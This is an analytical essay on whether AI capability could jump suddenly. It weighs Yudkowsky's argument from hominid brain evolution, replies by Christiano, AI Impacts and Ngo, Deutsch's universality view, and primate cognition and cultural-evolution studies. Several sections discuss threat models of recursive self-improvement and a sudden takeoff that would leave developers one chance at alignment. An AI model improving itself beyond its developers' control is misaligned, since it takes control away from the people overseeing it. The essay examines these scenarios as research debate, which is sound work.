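Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and then 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If gains had been getting ten times as hard, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky acknowledges that these are just names for convenient points in the fossil record, and that nobody has shown that the two steps were equally large. But he argues that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat all seem to have changed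 at a steady or slightly increasing rate, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

He has a better argument from energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution should favour using less energy, and the brain should shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain designs must have made further investment in brains more worthwhile. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

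This shows that the returns were good for most of the period, but not that they still are. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent times. He accepts that the benefits of more thinking or larger brains may have levelled off. Difficult births could also have limited head size, though he doubts that people are right at that limit.

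Selection on brains may also have become stronger over time. As hominids did more with their brains, competition between them would have depended more on who had the better one. This stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as further improvements became harder. Yudkowsky accepts part of this and concludes that evolution's apparent acceleration doesn't prove increasing returns. But he thinks returns can't have fallen too far, because a mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears by chance. If each improvement had brought much less advantage than the last, evolution would have slowed drastically, unless small improvements brought disproportionate rewards, as when everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer.

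The design of the brain also changed less than one might expect. Human and chimpanzee brains share nearly all their large structures, although the human prefrontal cortex is larger. Evolution can't build a complicated new organ quickly, because selection can't spread a gene that is useful only in combination with another until the other is common. A few hundred thousand generations were enough to enlarge and adjust an ape's brain, but not to replace it with a new design.

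Yudkowsky concludes from this that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since the last part was so short in evolution. This assumes that engineers follow roughly the same route as evolution. He allows that they might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like its brain, as chess programs match people at chess, in which case reaching *Homo sapiens* could still take a long time. Language models have taken a different route, since they learned from human writing and could produce essays before they could do much that an ape can do.

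Yudkowsky's remaining evidence is that only one species took over the niche for intelligence. He argues that if gains had been getting harder, other species should have nearly caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on poison. This evidence is weaker, because Neanderthals were close competitors and died out after modern humans spread into their territory. Bostrom's remark about getting there first also suggests another explanation. The first species to start accumulating technology could take over the world long before a rival evolved, regardless of how hard the next gain in intelligence was.

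To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky supposes that the mind being improved starts to do the improving. Evolution supplied fairly steady effort from outside. If intelligence is proportional to the total effort put into it, steady effort makes it rise in a straight line. Under the same relation, intelligence grows exponentially if the mind supplies the effort and a mind twice as intelligent supplies twice as much. But if each equal gain takes ten times as much effort as the one before, the effort needed soon far exceeds the extra effort the mind can supply, and self-improvement makes little difference.

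The hominid record gives some support to the first case over the second. But steady exponential growth has no threshold, since a less intelligent system starts lower on the same curve. Yudkowsky gets his threshold by also assuming that a mind below a certain level gets stuck, because it can't find improvements that are significant compared with those evolution has already accumulated. The growth of hominid brains gives no evidence that this level is the human one.

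### Whether our ancestors were just lucky

The objection from Shulman and Bostrom that made Chalmers rely less on evolution applies here too. Perhaps the step from apes to people was extremely unlikely and seems quick only because we are the ones looking back on it.

Yudkowsky answers with an example about lockpickers. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes more than five hours on average. One might average ten hours and another a hundred. Nearly everyone fails, but the few who succeed open the locks at times scattered across the five hours, and on average they spend no longer on the hundred-hour lock than on the ten-hour one.

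This is easier to see with two locks. Suppose lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and lock B takes between 0 and 20, with every time in each range equally likely. The chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours is 1 in 2,000, and the chance that B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 hours is 1 in 200, so the chance of both is 1 in 400,000. The chance is the same if A takes between 0.4 and 0.5 hours and B takes between 1.5 and 1.6. So if we look only at people who opened both locks in about two hours, we can't tell from their times which lock was harder.

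If evolution had to get through several hard steps of this kind, the survivors on a lucky planet should therefore find that the steps were spaced fairly evenly through its history. If there were five hard steps over four billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less would be about 0.6 per cent. The chance that it took fifty million years or less, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors to people, would be about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from ape to human was probably about as easy as it looks. The origin of life and the first many-celled organisms are better candidates for hard steps.

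The calculation assumes that each step is equally likely to happen at any moment, so it wouldn't apply to luck that had to come at a particular time, such as a brief change of climate that favoured one group of apes. With that exception, it's a good answer to the objection for the last part of our history, which is the only part the hominid argument depends on.

A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because half a wheel is no use to an animal, but people make them easily. If engineers and evolution do share an obstacle, Yudkowsky expects it to lie below mouse-level intelligence. One sign of it would be many different self-improving programs getting stuck at around the same low level. He would then worry about the first program to get past that level, because the rest of the way might be easy. He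 had little confidence in this advice because the argument behind it was so complicated.

### The version of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the argument more simply in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of a chimpanzee's, with no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains improved a little at a time, yet the gap between what humans and chimpanzees could do became enormous. They argue that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

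If Anyone Builds It admits that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold. We would first have to know what made the difference in humans, which might have been communication, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, several abilities that all had to be good enough at once, or something nobody has thought of. A model three or four times larger than today's might be enough, or it might take a new design and ten years of research. The book also notes that language or science might not act as a threshold for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

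Figures in a note on the same page make it hard to draw a lesson from brain size. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in about four years, or just over five successive fourfold increases. Each fourfold increase is about as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and ours, but none of them alone seems to have produced a comparable gap in ability.

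In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument. The argument is that evolution slowly built brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could improve them. By analogy, training would produce an AI that gains abilities much faster than training alone can add them. The comparison depends on AI training being like evolution in the respects that made the human jump so large, which Christiano disputes.

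### Whether evolution was selecting for the right thing

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to the hominid argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. As Richard Ngo quotes him in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Those abilities later gave humans their advantage, but they are largely separate from what a chimpanzee needs to do to survive and reproduce, so it would be unsurprising if some simple change made chimpanzees much better at technology. But AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

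Christiano adds that evolution can't select for skills that will matter only to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of intelligence goes to the group. For example, a person who passes on what they know may gain very little from doing so.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts similarly doubts that the difference between humans and other hominids is a good reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Humans have been far more successful than other hominids at some things, but it's unclear that they were disproportionately better at surviving and getting along with others in the short term, which is what evolution was selecting for. If evolution had selected for technological ability, a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have been humanlike but somewhat less capable. The group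 measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in technology, and the group had verified only about five.

AI Impacts also disputes the idea that a larger brain brings sudden gains. It replies that if adding computing power to AI worked so well, developers would have done it already, leaving no large unused gain at human level. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual people were far superior to apes on particular measures of cognition that evolution had plausibly favoured, or if this superiority explained our success better than the sharing of inventions does. It also wanted to know how intelligence depends on brain size. Yudkowsky partly answers this. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and von Neumann's brain was evidently not twice as large as other people's, so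 size alone is unlikely to explain what people can do.

Yudkowsky answered the essay in a 2021 written discussion with Christiano. He agrees that progress should look at least somewhat different when people select for general ability, but he thinks Christiano moves too quickly from "evolution was different" to "progress in AI will be smooth". Evolution improved brains for making hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. A fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape was enough. Whatever evolution was selecting for, this shows that a small change in design can greatly widen the range of things a mind can do, and AI researchers might come across such a change too.

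He also denies that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have a tenth of the effect. His examples are that chimpanzees don't drive cars with ten times the human accident rate, and that the Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. These examples show that sudden success is possible, but the count by AI Impacts suggests that it isn't common. Yudkowsky's point about the range of possible designs is harder to dismiss, because it rests on what happened to our ancestors.

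In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo tries to separate the two questions that Christiano's reply depends on. The first is whether human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. Ngo gives this about a 50 per cent chance. One reason for doubt is that culture may be of little use until a species copies accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through ten people on average before it is lost, and at 95 per cent it passes through twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution favours culture from the start.

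The other question is whether AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. Ngo gave this only a 30 per cent chance, because researchers may look in the wrong direction for years and then find a simple change that brings a large gain. A commenter noted that these numbers seem to leave Christiano's reply with little chance of being right. That chance would be about 15 per cent if the two questions were independent. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden change. He called his estimates very rough, and thought there was a good chance that, after such a long chain of arguments, the debate was no longer about what mattered.

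The AI researcher Rohin Shah defends Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He compares evolution to a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra seems to jump only because they had been trying to learn physics before. Shah thinks it doesn't matter how skilful AI developers are compared with evolution, as long as the developers choose between systems based on usefulness.

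Ngo suggests testing this with a thought experiment in which each generation of a population of monkeys is bred from those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Shah agrees with the view Ngo attributes to Christiano, that the monkeys' progress would be much more gradual than ours was. Ngo leans slightly the other way. AI developers do something similar when they keep the models that do best on useful tasks. If Anyone Builds It concedes that METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, has found fairly smooth exponential progress. Christiano would expect this, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that k can rise smoothly and still pass one.

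Christiano's reply seems to rebut the claim that AI must jump in ability at human level because our ancestors did. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument from the growth of hominid brains, which requires only steady returns, not a jump. If developers get useful systems at every stage, some should be useful for AI research before they match people in general ability. The threshold for self-improvement could then lie below human level.

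### Starting a civilization and improving AI

Even if Bostrom is right that people are only just clever enough to have started a civilization, it doesn't follow that an AI has to be as clever as people to improve AI. The first farmers had to find out for themselves which plants to grow, and their descendants took more than 11,000 years to build a computer. An AI begins with textbooks, programming languages and working examples of other AI systems. Improving on these may require much less inventiveness than people needed to create them.

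In other ways AI research may require more intelligence, since the average person can't do it. To build a civilization, a species needs only some members with exceptional ability, and it can wait centuries for them to be born. Copies of one average machine would all have the same average ability.

The two minimums can also differ because a mind can be much better at some tasks than at others. *Homo erectus* lived for well over a million years and, as far as anyone knows, never farmed. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, but with exceptional programming skill and great speed, might be able to improve itself to the level of *Homo sapiens*.

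## Whether general understanding is all or nothing

The comparison between hominids treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Some writers think its most important part is all or nothing: a mind either can form any concept and reason with it, or it can't. They believe humans gained this ability at some point in prehistory, so the average person already has it.

The idea comes from computing. A universal computer can carry out any calculation another computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A phone is universal, so it could run a supercomputer's weather forecast, though it might finish too late for the forecast to be useful. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic isn't universal, and making it faster wouldn't change that.

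### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues for this view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage reproduced in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, part of the world makes sense only to superhumans. He thinks believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the myth of Persephone.

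Deutsch guesses that any real AI would have the same general ability and would therefore be a person. He expects it to come "in a jump to universality", starting from something much less powerful. One of his examples is the history of numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits can express any whole number once their value depends on their position. He doesn't think a chatbot gets closer to thinking by becoming better at imitating people.

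In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the argument to machines that might surpass us. He says that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that artificial general intelligence (AGI, his term for AI that really thinks) can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can increase. He calls it a fallacy to worry that AGI is uniquely dangerous because it can run on ever better hardware, since the same hardware will speed up human thought. In his book, as quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, he sees no reason to treat AI as "a mould-breaking technology" when there are already billions of humans.

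The reply to Rees doesn't rule out an ordinary explanation that is too large for a human mind to hold. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would say that a computer could hold the explanation for us, but a commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. Someone who works with a pencil ends up with the important points in their head and can reason further with them. If a computer does all the reasoning and prints an answer, the person may not understand it.

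Another commenter points out that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. With an endless notebook and unlimited time, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write out in the observable universe. That wouldn't enable him to say anything illuminating about the result. In the book, Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, and only "tentatively" assumes that the various human abilities occur together. In 2019 he infers universal thought directly from universal computation, which seems to need a further argument.

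His claim that technology can equalise speed and memory is also doubtful in practice. Engineers can move an AI to a faster chip in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to do the same for a brain. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* adds that engineers can't take a powerful algorithm from an AI and install it in their own heads. For years after the first AGI, the machines could have a large advantage even if people could eventually follow every thought they had.

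### Why the same premise can lead to alarm

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from nearly the same premise as Deutsch. It argues that AI will change abruptly when it becomes generally intelligent, so its makers will have only one chance to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals they intend.

According to the essay, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. People can combine simple things into a new concept and reason about it directly, as when a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy or many traders become a market. The new concept follows different rules from its parts. Since nobody knows in advance what the next concept will be like, a mind has to be able to deal with any concept, or it will eventually get stuck.

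The essay argues that the language models of the time seemed to lack this ability. If someone told a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it answered 2. The essay's explanation is that training had already given the model a general method for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and the model only had to fill in the blank. It had such methods for almost everything people had thought of, but it couldn't add one that training hadn't supplied. An AI that crossed the line could add new methods by thinking, and the essay says recursive self-improvement starts at exactly this point. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to include AI that speeds up its human developers.

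Deutsch and the essay therefore agree that people have passed the threshold for general understanding and that no different kind of understanding lies beyond it. They disagree about how much quantitative differences matter. Deutsch thinks people can compensate for them, while the essay predicts that a machine with more computing power and working memory would easily outdo people. The essay has the stronger case, since two chess players can both know all the rules and one can still lose every game.

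But a sharp line alone does not imply a sudden jump. The first generally intelligent AI might be weak, according to the essay, because the new ability might have little computing power and the system might seldom use it. *Homo sapiens*, for example, spent thousands of years hunting and gathering with a modern brain. The essay's prediction is still a large jump, because developers already train their models with far more computing power than general intelligence requires, so the first model to acquire it would have that power available. This is a claim about how companies build AI, and it could be wrong even if general intelligence is all or nothing.

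The line would also be hard to find. The essay argues that nobody can tell a weak AGI from a very good system of the older kind by watching what it does. Inventing a new field of science would be proof, but a weak AGI couldn't do that, and neither can most people. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a similar objection to a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch replied that AGI can't be tested for the way software is tested, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

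If no test can detect the line, steady progress on tests doesn't rule it out, but no one can use the line to predict when self-improvement will begin either. A commenter on the essay suggested a test that would remove everything about some scientific field from a model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to invent the field. Success would be strong evidence of general ability, but failure would mean little, since most people would fail too.

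### How far the comparison with computers goes

Universality is surprisingly easy to achieve in computing. A commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* mentions Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. This is enough to make a universal computer, though an impractical one. Once a system has crossed this low threshold, its usefulness depends on its speed, memory and programs. The commenter asks what we would expect to see if minds were similar and even simple neural networks from around 1995 had already crossed the threshold.

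A universal machine can be too slow to be useful in practice. If a processor carries out a billion steps a second, a person with a pencil doing one step a second could follow everything it did, but would need nearly 32 years to get through one second of its work. The essay itself quotes a remark about an algorithm that is described as the fastest possible for all problems but would need a computer bigger than the universe.

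In reply to the commenter, the essay argued that if people weren't fully general, the world should be more baffling than it is. For example, we might see octopuses regularly doing things that benefited them and be unable to work out why. Yet people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour. This is some evidence that we are more general than octopuses, but it doesn't show that we can understand everything. A commenter on Deutsch's view observed that if there were something no human could think of, we would at most notice that we were confused.

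Memory is also a limit. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and this may matter more than how much the brain can store. *Evolution of the human brain* gives an estimate of 1.25 trillion bytes for storage, about as much as an ordinary hard drive, and people can keep any amount on paper. Writing things down helps much less with holding them in mind together.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that a universal machine could in theory speak any language, solve physics problems and change a baby, but that this doesn't show how to build one. Deutsch agrees, and adds that the machine would mainly lack knowledge. Both think that gaining knowledge takes experiments, which a machine can't speed up just by thinking faster. Deutsch calls the runaway one of the least plausible parts of the usual disaster story.

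He also thinks our ancestors could already think in the full sense, but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, a population of universal minds can have a multiplication factor, k, well below one for a very long time.

Deutsch argues that universality is necessary in the long run. If someone in 1900 had built a machine to look for better ways of generating electricity, but had made it incapable of thinking about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can say in advance which ideas solving a problem will require, so any fixed limit on the ideas a machine can have will eventually stop its progress.

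This seems right, but "eventually" may be a long time. The machine of 1900 could have spent decades improving turbines and inventing solar cells. An AI with a similar blind spot could keep k above one through many rounds of improvement, and when it got stuck, the people working with it could investigate what it had missed, such as uranium in the 1900 example.

A gradual change in how well a mind reasons may also cause a sharp change in what it can do. The table shows how often a mind that reasons in steps would finish a chain of reasoning correctly if one uncorrected mistake ruined the result.

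| Accuracy at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, an argument of 1,000 steps goes from almost impossible to routine. This could look like a new ability to someone who saw only the finished arguments. But the change comes at a different accuracy for each length of argument, so performance on a mix of long and short problems would improve fairly steadily. Even if universality itself is all or nothing, the abilities that depend on it could arrive over a long period.

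### A larger primate brain

If people had crossed a line that no other animal has, we might expect their brains to contain something new. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons in different species by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid containing the cell nuclei, then counting the nuclei in small samples to estimate the number in the whole brain.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a gorilla's about 30 billion, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain still follows the same rules as other primate brains. It has the mass one would predict from its number of neurons, and its cortex has the predicted volume. The number of neurons in the cortex relative to the rest of the brain isn't the highest among primates, and only the total number of neurons is remarkable. *The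 significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* explains that primates have an advantage over other mammals because they pack more neurons into the same volume.

The total number of neurons isn't a reliable guide to intelligence across all mammals, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

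Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* argues that neuron count alone doesn't explain human thinking, since some parts of the brain have grown more than others. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, describes a very large expansion at the front end of the human brain and links it to more abstract thinking. But the review also finds a continuum between humans and other primates in what the prefrontal cortex does, with basic processes such as working memory much more developed in people.

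These findings make it less likely that human understanding needed a new kind of brain tissue, but they don't rule out a new way of using the same tissue. An engineer can build a pocket calculator and a universal computer from the same kind of transistor, and you couldn't tell which was which by counting the transistors.

### More capacity or a new ability

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a special ability or just more of the abilities that other animals have. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues for the second view, proposing that genetic changes gradually increased how much information the brain can process and share between systems such as memory, attention and learning. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the paper, *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi contrasts this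 with "silver bullet" theories, in which one cognitive change separates humans from other species.

Their main objection to such theories is that the experiments behind them usually don't separate lacking a special ability from being unable to keep track of enough information to use it. Either could make monkeys fail a test of that ability. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives an example based on the paper. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to remember at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never see the pattern, so a small increase in memory produces an ability that was completely absent before.

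The exact number of items an animal must remember depends on its method. An animal that compared each item with the one two places back would need to remember only two items and whether the last comparison had matched. A better method can therefore do the same job as a larger memory, so it is hard to tell from test results alone which one people gained.

The best-known result against a human advantage in memory comes from chimpanzees. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes a test by Inoue and Matsuzawa, published in 2007, in which numerals appeared briefly at different places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in numerical order. After seeing five numerals for a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu got them right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

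But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Silberberg and Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised the task could match his accuracy, and Cook and Wilson reached a similar conclusion the following year. Ayumu's performance shows that some chimpanzees can remember a briefly seen display very well, but not that they have better working memory than people.

The task also tests more than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a 2023 study, used sets such as 5, 12, 13, 16 and 19. The chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals increased, even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of the difficulty lay in putting two-digit numbers in order. To measure memory, researchers have to subtract that part. People could still have greater overall capacity than chimpanzees without winning at every memory game.

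According to the rival theories, people gained a particular ability to handle nested structure. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the only part of language unique to humans might be recursion, which lets a speaker put one phrase inside another of the same kind without a fixed limit. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues extend this idea beyond language. They suggest that people store shapes, tunes and sequences as short mental programs, so that ABABABAB becomes "repeat AB four times".

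Dehaene's group tested the idea by having people and baboons pick the odd one out of six four-sided figures. The odd one always had one corner moved by the same distance. People found this much easier when the figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. The effect appeared in French kindergarten children and in Himba adults in Namibia who had never been to school. The baboons did not show it, even after long training.

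The evidence from nested sequences is less clear. Ferrigno, Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon taught people and three rhesus monkeys to touch bracket symbols in nested order, with one pair inside another, then tested them on new combinations of brackets. Children aged three to five and adults from the United States and the Bolivian Amazon used the nested order spontaneously. The monkeys used it too, but only after more exposure. That counts against the claim that other animals completely lack recursion, though a monkey might have learned which symbols tend to come early or late rather than how the pairs nest.

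The evidence on sequences seems to favour a difference of degree. The result with shapes is harder to explain by memory alone, because all six figures stay in view. Dehaene's theory could still be right about how people think but wrong that this required a separate change in the brain, if mental programs became useful once the brain had enough capacity to run them.

### Gradual gains or a missing piece

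If people are cleverer because they have more capacity, AI should improve gradually as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Particular abilities could still appear suddenly, as with ABAB, but they would appear at many different sizes. No single size would be the human level, and there would be no reason to expect k to pass 1 at any of these sizes in particular.

If people gained a specific new ability, AI's capabilities might jump when it gains the same one. The jump needn't start or end at human level. If a system already had far more knowledge and memory than a person, it could go straight from worse than people at most research to much better. The LessWrong essay describes a similar risk.

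But AI may not lack what our ancestors lacked. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a writer using the name rwallace, who argues that a chimpanzee could make a near-discontinuous jump to human intelligence because it lacked only symbolic intelligence in an otherwise highly developed mind. Computers have been good with symbols from the beginning, so he sees no similar jump ahead. The page's counterargument is that calculators handle symbols better than people do but have no power to rule the world. Both points seem fair. Programs have read nested formulas since the 1950s, so if AI still lacked something, it was presumably the ability to learn from experience which symbols to use.

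In the experiment with shapes, Dehaene's group found that ordinary image-recognition networks made much the same errors as baboons, while a model that used exact geometric rules matched human performance. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that large networks trained on much more data behaved more like people, even without built-in rules of geometry. This suggests that the difference between baboons and people comes from capacity rather than a missing piece, at least for this one simple ability.

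Archaeology also gives the capacity account some support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) measures how much information rows of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could have carried. They could have carried about as much as the earliest proto-cuneiform, a Mesopotamian forerunner of writing, but clearly less than its later forms. This is only an upper limit, since varied marks may mean very little. But if people had the capacity for such a system 40,000 years ago, it took them roughly another 35,000 years to develop writing.

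## Whether the human leap came from brains or from shared culture

The people who made those marks presumably had brains much like ours, so brains alone don't easily explain why writing took so long to appear. Writing depended on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Some researchers think cumulative culture accounts for most of the difference between people and apes.

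The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) put this idea into mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the debate about AI, Robin Hanson holds a similar view, as does the writer Magnus Vinding in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Vinding points out that early humans, like chimpanzees, had no science or advanced technology, which developed later. An early human presumably had the potential to learn physics, but there was nobody to teach it. On this view, when Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a slightly upgraded chimpanzee's and then marvel at what humans can do, they are comparing a chimpanzee with a person who has inherited thousands of years of other people's discoveries.

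A machine could therefore match a human brain and still lack whatever made people powerful as a group. It could also get much of that from human writing long before it matched a human brain.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If people are more intelligent than apes in general, a young child should outperform an ape by about the same margin on every kind of task. If people instead have special skills for learning from each other, the child should be far ahead on social tasks and roughly level on the rest.

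*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. All of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing the larger of two quantities. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, and copying a solution they had just watched.

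| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Among the chimpanzees, 74 per cent managed to use a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, compared with 23 per cent of the children.

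Much of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from social learning, which had only three trials. Children averaged about 69 per cent on the other two social scales and chimpanzees about 49 per cent, so without social learning the gap falls from 38 points to 20. That is still a clear difference, but the children had been using language for about a year, so they already had some practice at learning from other people.

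Herrmann and colleagues also consider another explanation, that people may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Although the averages for causality were about equal, the children did better when they had to work out a cause before acting, for example by judging from a noise which container held the reward.

Equal scores on the physical tasks may not mean equal intelligence either. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys did about as well as apes, although their brains are much smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Perhaps brain size matters little for these skills, but the tests may also be too easy or too coarse to detect differences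 in general intelligence.

The difference in age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had years of development ahead of them. By adulthood, the children would be far better than any chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks, and the experiment can't show how much of that improvement would come from a maturing brain and how much from learning from other people.

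The direct test would be to raise a healthy child without any culture, which would be unethical. A participant in the online discussion *How Smart Are Humans?* mentions Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so her case doesn't show what the lack of language or culture does by itself.

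### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich's model explains how a group can gain or lose skills while everyone's brain stays the same. For example, N people in a population might learn to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the expert, because watching the expert doesn't show them everything the expert knows. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

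The most likely result for a learner is a skill level that is lower than the expert's by an amount α (alpha). The spread of the learners' results around that level is β (beta). The average skill in the population then changes each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where z is the average skill, ln is the natural logarithm and ε is about 0.577. This constant comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve that Henrich uses for the learners' results.

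If the skills of N people follow this curve, the most skilled person is ahead of the average person by β ln N. The average learner falls short of the most skilled person by α − βε, which is a little less than α because the few lucky learners pull the average up. According to the formula, the new generation will be more skilled on average than the old one if the most skilled person's lead is larger than the average learner's shortfall.

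Gains and losses balance at N* = exp(α/β − ε), the critical number of learners. A skill improves when there are more learners than this and deteriorates when there are fewer. The table compares a population of 4,000 learners with one of 800. It sets β at 1, so the changes are in units of β.

| α/β | Critical number of learners (N*), about | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
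|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a skill only slightly harder to copy needs a much larger population. Variety among the learners helps, even when it comes from mistakes, because a wider spread makes it more likely that someone improves on the expert.

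Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. Suppose one group has 2,000 learners, another has 1,000, and α/β is 8 for a particular skill. The larger group will get better at the skill and the smaller group will gradually lose it. As with Fermi's pile, the process dies out below a critical size and grows above it, but here the threshold applies to the size of the population and not to any individual in it.

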